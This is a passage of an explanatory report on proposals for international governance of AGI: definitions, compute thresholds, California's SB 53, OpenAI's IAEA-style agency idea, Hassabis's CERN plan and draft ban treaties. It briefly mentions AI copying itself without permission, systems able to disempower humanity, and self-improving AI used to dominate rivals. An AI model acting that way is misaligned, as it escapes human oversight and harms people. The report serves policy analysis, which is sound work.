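# Calls for global governance of AGI, and AI developers' promises to inform the public about its benefits and dangers

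## What governing AGI internationally means, and how a proposal differs from a commitment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are all trying to build it. Since 2023, people at these companies have asked governments to agree on international rules for it, and the companies have promised to tell the public what the technology can do and what could go wrong. A call for a treaty is a proposal about what others should do, whereas a promise to publish a safety report commits the company itself, and the public can hold the company to it if the wording allows.

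### What the words mean

The term AGI is older than any of these companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, traces it to a 1997 paper on international security, which used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that their co-author Shane Legg of Google DeepMind independently came up with the term in 2001 for a book title.

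Developers still disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's researchers divide AGI into levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for the level called Exceptional AGI, a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

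A system could meet one of these definitions but not the other. One that drafts contracts, proves theorems and reads medical scans better than 99% of specialists, but needs a person to start and steer every job, might count as AGI under DeepMind's definition but not be "highly autonomous" enough for OpenAI's. A system that did most paid work unattended, a little better than the average employee, might meet OpenAI's definition but not DeepMind's. OpenAI's wording is also imprecise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means.

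Researchers have tried to replace the wording with scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, adapts psychologists' tests of ten mental abilities, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, but they compare the system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school and report a percentile for each faculty instead of a single score. So "human-level" can mean the level of a typical adult who finished secondary school, a well-educated adult or one of the best specialists in a field, depending on the paper.

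For years, a contract clause provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces its wording from 2019 to its apparent end in April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that it had become a marketing term. Outside evaluators were unconvinced for more technical reasons. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on one well-known test with supporting software that rival developers cannot use, but 62.7% with the neutral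 version, and that the test's organisers did not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Parties to an international agreement that took effect "when AGI arrives" would presumably have the same argument, with more at stake.

Lawmakers have therefore looked for a measurable criterion, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California used it in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, this made California the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety. The law's text, archived in the AGORA collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a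 model or started to, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. In ordinary use, "frontier developer" more loosely means a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

A major advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute measures effort, and the effort needed to reach a given ability keeps shrinking. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost about $1 million four years later. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations, so a developer could eventually reach a dangerous ability while staying under a compute threshold. To address this, California requires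 officials to review its definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. Another option is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which extra safeguards or a stop are required. This targets ability itself, but brings back the problem of measuring it.

Two more terms describe what might follow AGI or arrive with it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against rushing to build it, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said in June 2026 that it had not yet built one. A partial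 form already exists, as Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, while people still chose most of the problems. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that nobody had achieved the full form as of late November. Recursive self-improvement matters to diplomats because treaties usually take years, and Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research could accelerate itself and leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

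### Why national rules may not be enough, and the case that they could be

Most arguments for international rules start from the fact that harm crosses borders. Someone can use a model from one country to attack a power grid in another, or to design a chemical weapon for use in a third. Ho and ten colleagues, including people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that passes it, because foreign products and the effects of foreign accidents still enter.

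A country that slows its AI developers down may lose ground to one that doesn't, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. Companies within one country face the same pressure. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If the lead is three months, six weeks uses up half of it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its own pause in September had set it back competitively, and asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind. Both companies had first accepted a delay of their own, which is some reason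 to doubt that they only wanted to slow their rivals down.

The remaining worry is that developers will move their work to wherever the rules are loosest. If one country demands expensive tests, a developer could train its models in another. This seems the weakest of the three arguments, at least for now. Threatening to leave is easy, but moving large data centres and hundreds of specialists is slow and expensive. The argument would be stronger if training became cheap enough for many more actors to attempt. Ho and colleagues also argue for common rules on commercial grounds, because developers may decline to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

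One objection to international governance is that a few countries host nearly all frontier development, with most of the leading AI computing power in the United States and China. Those countries could regulate most of it with their own laws, without waiting for nearly two hundred governments to agree. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes an American case for this view. It argues that international institutions are weakening, and that any body that really controlled advanced AI would conflict with the sovereignty of the countries under it. It therefore recommends that the United States focus on domestic rules and design them so that other countries can adopt them later, because chances for cooperation may be brief and a country with a working system is best placed to use them.

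The reply deals fairly well with relocation, since developers have few places to move to, and it shows that useful rules can begin without most countries signing anything. It is much weaker on competition. Neither the United States nor China can bind the other's developers by law, and each government can cite the other as its reason for not regulating. The concentration of computing power mostly reduces the number of parties that must agree, perhaps to two. That concentration may also be temporary if training costs keep falling.

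### What an international arrangement could do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies could perform. For most purposes, these can be grouped into five, which have rather different aims and face different problems.

- Shared scientific assessment gives governments a common account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho and colleagues expect an AI version to suffer from thin research and from attempts to politicise it.
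- Common standards tell developers everywhere which tests and safeguards they owe. The International Civil Aviation Organization does something similar for air travel. AI changes much faster than aircraft do, so the standards could be out of date soon after the parties adopt them.
- Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, though they add that rival powers may share an interest in safe systems.
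- Enforcement is what happens to a party that cheats. The IAEA can find a breach, but it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where politics takes over. With AI the obvious lever is supply: American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already keep certain AI chips and chip-making machines from China. Those controls serve one side of a rivalry, though, and enforce no rule that both sides accepted.
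- Sharing of benefits gives countries without frontier developers some access to the technology, much as Gavi, a public-private partnership, does with vaccines. OpenAI listed fair distribution and fair access among its questions for a global conversation in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The difficulty is that a system useful for medicine may be useful for weapons too.

These functions depend on one another. Inspectors need a standard written in terms they can measure, and penalties require inspectors whom both sides believe. Sharing seems to serve fairness more than safety, but Ho and colleagues speculate that access to the best systems could persuade a country to accept the other functions.

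An arrangement can also take several legal forms. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. An agency is a standing organisation with staff and a budget, and states often create one by treaty, as they did the IAEA. A club is a smaller group of states that set rules among themselves and may keep some advantages for members. In June 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led club at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada said yes and that nothing binding came of it. A club is quicker to form than a worldwide treaty, but one without China leaves half of the competitive problem unsolved. A voluntary accord is a public promise without legal force, which governments or companies can sign within weeks and leave just as easily.

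### Proposals, commitments, and how to test a commitment

A proposal is a statement of what governments or the whole industry should do, and it does not bind the person who makes it. A commitment is a company's public statement of what it will do itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each published a plan for regulation in the summer of 2026, and the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. The calls for regulation in these plans are proposals, so nobody breaks a promise if Congress ignores them.

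Proposals and commitments often appear together. On 30 November 2026 Amodei urged Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their newest models to train later ones. The same day, Anthropic said that it would itself wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. A company that would fall behind by waiting may reasonably offer a short wait alone and a longer one if its competitors must wait too, so the gap needn't be hypocrisy. But a company could use the same reasoning to excuse itself from almost anything until a law is passed, so it helps to record what a company has proposed separately from what it has committed to do.

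For the undertakings, five questions do most of the sorting:

1. Is it specific? One should be able to describe an action that would clearly break it.
2. Is it dated? A promise without a deadline or a triggering event can always be kept later.
3. Can outsiders check it, or does the evidence stay inside the company?
4. Who checks? A regulator with a duty to look differs from a journalist who may or may not be interested.
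5. What follows a breach: a fine, a loss of reputation, or nothing?

Suppose an AI company promises to "help the public understand AI". A free course would fit that description, but so would a podcast or an advertisement. The promise has no deadline, and the company hasn't said how much understanding it is aiming for or how anyone would measure it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise. No one in particular is responsible for checking, and it is hard to see what would count as a breach or what would happen after one.

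The other promise is to "publish a safety report with every major model release". The release sets the deadline, and anyone can check online whether the report is there. But the company decides which releases are "major", and a two-page document might count as a report. The promise also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally, because they are never released. Checking that a report exists is much easier than checking that its figures are right. Without a law to enforce the promise, a company that breaks it faces some embarrassment but no legal penalty.

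SB 53 turns a stricter version of nearly the same promise into law. A frontier developer must publish a report by the time it offers the public a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and creates civil penalties. A company may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

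That answers all five questions better than the voluntary version does, even though an analysis for the California State Assembly described the law as taking "a very light-touch approach". Some weaknesses remain. Each large developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and explains in its published framework how it does so. It also sends a state emergency office summaries of its assessments of the risks from models used internally, by default every three months, but California exempts those summaries from its public records law.

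## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspection agency

OpenAI set out its idea of an international AI inspectorate in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short blog post of 22 May 2023. In the post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested that governments treat superintelligence somewhat like nuclear energy. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

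### The points of the proposal

The three founders first proposed coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a joint project that would take in existing efforts. Or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation backing the agreement.

The proposal specified neither a growth rate nor a unit for measuring it. Suppose the parties agreed that training compute could at most double each year. If algorithms also became twice as efficient each year, a developer that kept to the limit would still get four times as much out of its training as the year before. A limit on test scores would avoid that problem, but the parties would have to agree on the tests.

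In their second point, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would "likely" eventually need "something like an IAEA", with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a system. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this feasible. They proposed that companies first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

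The proposal's third point was that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe, and that OpenAI was working on it. In July 2023 the company promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team doing the work. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would face no such licences or audits. The founders thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and worried that rules for weaker systems would distract from the dangerous ones. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* noted that it was unclear which models would be exempt.

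The post also explains why OpenAI didn't simply propose to stop. The founders argued that stopping would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But an agency with authority over every effort above a threshold would need to do much the same kind of searching, because it would have to find even the efforts whose owners keep quiet about them. The search would probably be easier, since fewer people would have a reason to hide from an agency that permits most work.

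### What became of the promise of public input

Finally, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems. It admitted that it didn't know how to arrange this, but said it planned to experiment. Unlike the proposal for an agency, the plan to experiment committed OpenAI to doing something, though the commitment was easy to meet.

Three days later OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", but warned that the results would not bind the company for the time being. In January 2024 it described what the teams had learned: participants often changed their views, people with limited access to digital technology were hard to recruit, and a process that aims for consensus tends to leave out minority opinions. OpenAI then formed a team called Collective Alignment to bring public input into its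 models. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey of more than a thousand people, compared their preferences with its Model Spec (its rulebook for how its models should behave), and changed some passages where the two differed.

OpenAI did experiment, but a survey about how a chatbot should answer falls far short of the "strong public oversight" that its 2023 post called for, which would cover the most powerful systems and decisions to deploy them. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Altman still defended the principle at the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

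### How the IAEA inspects

The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its inspectors' present role comes mostly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

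Safeguards work a little like a bank audit. The state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. The operator of each site keeps accounts, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They weigh and measure material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. The central sum is simple:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

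If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors measure 89.7 kg, 0.3 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement errors or residue in pipes can cause such a gap, as can theft, so the inspectors work out whether it is larger than errors and residue can explain.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would be dangerous. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much plutonium within about a month if it is ready for use in a weapon.

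The IAEA's Board of Governors reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, the same five nuclear powers, can veto a response.

This system failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq and to stop one in North Korea. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme while they were checking the material it had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that agree to it. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that their samples didn't match the plutonium the government had declared. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council the next year, but North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and tested a bomb in 2006. Quartz cited North Korea and the budget cuts that the IAEA's director general complained of in 2019 as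 reasons to doubt that an AI agency would do better.

### How well the comparison holds for AI

The comparison is strongest for computer chips. Frontier training needs many advanced chips, few companies can make them, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and estimate the most computation a site could put into training. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At an average of 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and 10,000 chips would take about 290 days.

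But inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for by counting them, because the same chips can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) makes the related point that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, while outsiders have little view of what goes on in a data centre. This somewhat overstates the difference, because inspectors can walk into a data centre too. They can't recognise a forbidden training run by looking at the machines, though, so they would need records or technical methods of checking the computation, which a draft treaty on superintelligence tries to specify.

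AI also has no natural equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the training costs that Ho and colleagues cited fell tenfold every two years. At that rate, 8 kg would become 80 g after four years. A threshold set in computing operations would become outdated more slowly than one set in dollars, but the agency would still have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring in developers who had previously been exempt.

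A worse problem is that a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, can be copied. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nuclear accounting can detect the theft of plutonium because the material goes missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place. A thief would still need chips to run a large model, and inspectors could look for those, but running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspections of training would therefore have to come with strict security for the finished model, which may be why OpenAI included "levels of security" among the things its agency would regulate.

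Private ownership seems to be a smaller problem than people often think. The IAEA makes agreements with states, which then require their companies, including private electricity companies, to cooperate. Trade secrets are a bigger difficulty. A frontier developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who learns enough to verify a training run might learn enough to help a competitor.

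An international AI agency would also need to adapt faster than the IAEA did. Thirteen years passed between the IAEA's founding and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force, and the agency took six years to close the gap that Iraq had exposed in 1991. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described systems that could do software tasks that take a person more than an hour. Ten months later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The two descriptions don't measure the same thing, but an agency that took six years to revise its rules would probably be useless for AI. An AI agency would need the power to change its own thresholds without a new treaty.

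A less discussed mismatch, which may matter more than these, is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Those two countries have most of the world's leading AI computing power, so an AI agency with authority over "any effort above" a threshold would have to start with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent because it imposes the same duties on all members and provides for inspections of private chemical plants.

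The bargain would also have to be different. In a July 2026 Financial Times opinion article, according to SiliconANGLE, Altman proposed a US-led forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This resembles the nuclear bargain and might attract a country without a frontier developer, but it offers much less to China, which has its own developers. The United States and China could instead offer each other restraint, which each would want to be able to verify.

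### CERN, Hassabis and the four models

An inspection agency would leave companies competing with each other. Demis Hassabis has long been interested in a different arrangement, and in interviews in early 2025 he described three bodies. The first was a "CERN for AGI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, where countries would work together on the last steps towards AGI and try to make them safe. The second, like the IAEA, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The third, above the other two, would be something like a technical United Nations, where many countries would decide how to use the resulting systems.

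The combination makes sense because each body makes up for a weakness in the others. A joint laboratory can't deal with countries that stay out, so it needs a monitor. A forum is also needed to settle who benefits from a successful system, since a monitor doesn't do that. OpenAI's first option for coordination in 2023, a government project that existing efforts would join, was close to the CERN part, though OpenAI didn't explain in its post how the project would work.

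CERN is a loose comparison. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. Its member states can accept these terms because particle physics has few immediate commercial or military uses. The results of a joint AGI project would have both commercial and military value, and publishing the weights could make them available to the people the monitor was supposed to stop. A single project would also concentrate power in whoever ran it. That seems hard to reconcile with *Built for broad benefit*, in which OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the safer future is one in which power is broadly distributed.

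Ho and colleagues, whose list of functions for international bodies came up earlier, also sketched four institutions that could perform them.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus about opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help countries to adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that develops or buys advanced systems and spreads access to them.
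- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, with plenty of compute and access to advanced models, to work on safety.

OpenAI's agency is a strong version of the Governance Organisation, with powers over deployment that go beyond setting standards. The Safety Project resembles CERN but is more modest than Hassabis's version, because it would study how to make advanced systems safe and leave the companies to build them, which avoids a monopoly. However, Ho and colleagues recognised that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that it would depend on those companies for access to their models. Neither OpenAI's nor Hassabis's scheme has a close counterpart to the Commission, although an agency that had to set capability thresholds would first need some agreed account of the evidence.

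By the summer of 2026 Hassabis, who was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, was promoting a standards body, which would be much easier to start. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body of independent experts, with funding from the leading AI companies, that would review models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* explains that developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. ITPro doubted that foreign companies would have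 much reason to submit to an American body other than access to the American market.

Hassabis had not given up his larger ambition. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table, Hassabis calls for a global* (2026) reports that in talks with other AI leaders he compared the body's eventual international role to that of the IAEA. Still, a national standards body that might one day become international is much less than the three institutions he had described the year before.

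### What OpenAI has asked for since

In the week before the 2023 blog post, Altman had asked the US Congress for a new agency that would license the development of large AI models. In May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. A licence to develop a model isn't quite the same as approval to release it, but both let a government refuse permission in advance, and on that point he appears to have reversed his position.

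OpenAI did not mention an inspection agency in its recommendations of November 2025. It wanted frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles, and most uses of AI at roughly the existing level to face minimal new regulation. The company expected ordinary regulation to achieve little if superintelligence arrived unusually fast, and proposed in that case to work closely with the executive branch and related agencies of several countries, such as their AI safety institutes. However, it left open whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

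One could read this as the 2023 position without the agency. The 2023 post also exempted systems below a threshold, so light rules for the models of 2025 don't contradict it. But OpenAI never said where the threshold was, so it can support strict rules for future systems indefinitely while arguing that each of its current systems is below the threshold.

OpenAI returned to the idea of an international agency in 2026. In February, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need an organisation like the IAEA to coordinate regulation, according to Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief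 scientist, wrote that there should "ultimately be an international organization", and that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. This revived the idea of limiting the pace of progress, but they again gave no figure for the limit.

By then, though, OpenAI wanted such a body to have fewer powers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American federal law, would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it also specifies that the center's job is "not to approve or block deployments". The forum that Altman proposed in July would establish standards and analyse risks. He listed the IAEA as one of its models, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

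In September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for mandatory national rules and for compatible international standards on when developers should slow down or stop. Lehane added that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. An accompanying proposal called for the United States to lead the work on standards through existing networks of AI safety institutes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements.

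OpenAI may have been asking for what it thought it could get. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council that same month, and it would have been odd for OpenAI to insist on one while asking Washington to lead. OpenAI had also expected in its 2023 post that voluntary measures and national laws would come before the agency, and Lehane's list roughly follows that order. Even so, if OpenAI sincerely wanted an inspectorate later, it could have said which powers the agency should eventually have, and it mostly avoided doing so in its public statements of 2026.

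Altman was apparently more direct with his staff. In mid-October he presented three ways the race to superintelligence might end, according to several retellings of a report by The Information, a technology news site. One was an agency like the IAEA. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) says the agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor global compute use, which is close to the original proposal. Another, which Altman called the "Demis plan", would merge the main developers into one organisation modelled on CERN. In the third, which he called terrible, a single company with a self-improving system would become powerful enough to cut its rivals off from chips.

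Infobae and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* both report that Altman seemed to favour the agency. Inc. Russia says only that OpenAI's leaders intended to choose a position within a year. It adds that Altman complained that there were few workable proposals for a speed limit on AI development. OpenAI had suggested such a limit in 2023 without the details needed to make it workable. Its proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared limits on capability tries to supply some of them.

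OpenAI has therefore modified the 2023 proposal rather than abandoned it. An international body remains its stated long-term aim, and the idea of slowing down has become more prominent since the summer of 2026. But OpenAI now expects the United States to lead, and it no longer supports requiring governments to approve models in advance. Its public proposals up to autumn 2026 also leave out the power to restrict deployment, which did the most to make the original agency resemble an inspectorate that could enforce its rules. Whether OpenAI restores that power may depend on which of the three endings it decides to back.

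## The calls for a ban, and a draft treaty that would enforce one

In 2023 OpenAI proposed an agency that would have let companies keep building towards superintelligence under supervision. Others have since asked governments to ban that work, or to ban particular uses and abilities of AI. Most of these calls are short and leave the details to diplomats. But one group of researchers drafted a full treaty, with numerical limits, a register of chips and rules for inspectors, which is detailed enough to let readers assess whether a ban could work.

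### Who asked for a ban, and what came of it

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk), describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would prevent that combination and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three. Governments would make companies measure and report the computing they use to train and run models, then cap both. The chips themselves could help enforce the caps. The cap on running models could restrain a stolen copy, which a cap on training can't. Anyone who combined the three properties would be liable for the harm even if they had taken care. Aguirre thought the main thing missing was political will. California's SB 53 has since adopted the measuring but not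 the caps.

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It was aimed at diplomats and asked governments to reach an agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line is a specific prohibition, either on a use of AI (such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons) or on an AI's behaviour (such as copying itself without permission). The organisers give examples but don't endorse a particular list, which probably made the call easier to sign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed.

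The organisers' timetable was less strict than their headline demand. By the end of 2026, they hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them. Neither had appeared by early December. The closest step was a joint call by 22 political leaders on 21 September 2026, which asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

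Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, made no better progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger. Three days later, the UN secretary-general gave governments another year to agree on safeguards for AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

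The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asks for more. According to *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published by its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will happen "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than a thousand signatories at the launch, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A count on the institute's website, apparently of signatures, later stood at about 134,000. But the statement gives no test for either condition and names nobody to decide whether they have been met, so the ban could end early or last for ever, depending on who was judging.

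In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with the same aim. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, and the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) mentions prison terms of up to 20 years.

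The bill would cover many more systems than the statement. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and some existing models might qualify, depending on which tests a court accepted. The statement's sponsors had in mind systems that significantly outperform all humans, so someone could sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradiction. The summary's other definition covers systems capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity, a capability that nobody can test directly.

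The bill's prospects were poor from the start. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill's full text was not yet out and its support was unclear. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November, in response to new proposals from Dario Amodei, who rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

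### The draft's limits on training and chips

A treaty that caps training compute is an older idea. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one as a moratorium on dangerous development, drawing on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out the treaty article by article, with a commentary on each.

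They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would never have to show that a system fits this definition, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt at superintelligence. This avoids the quarrel over words that makes "when AGI arrives" such a poor trigger for a treaty. The limits are numbers of operations:

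- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
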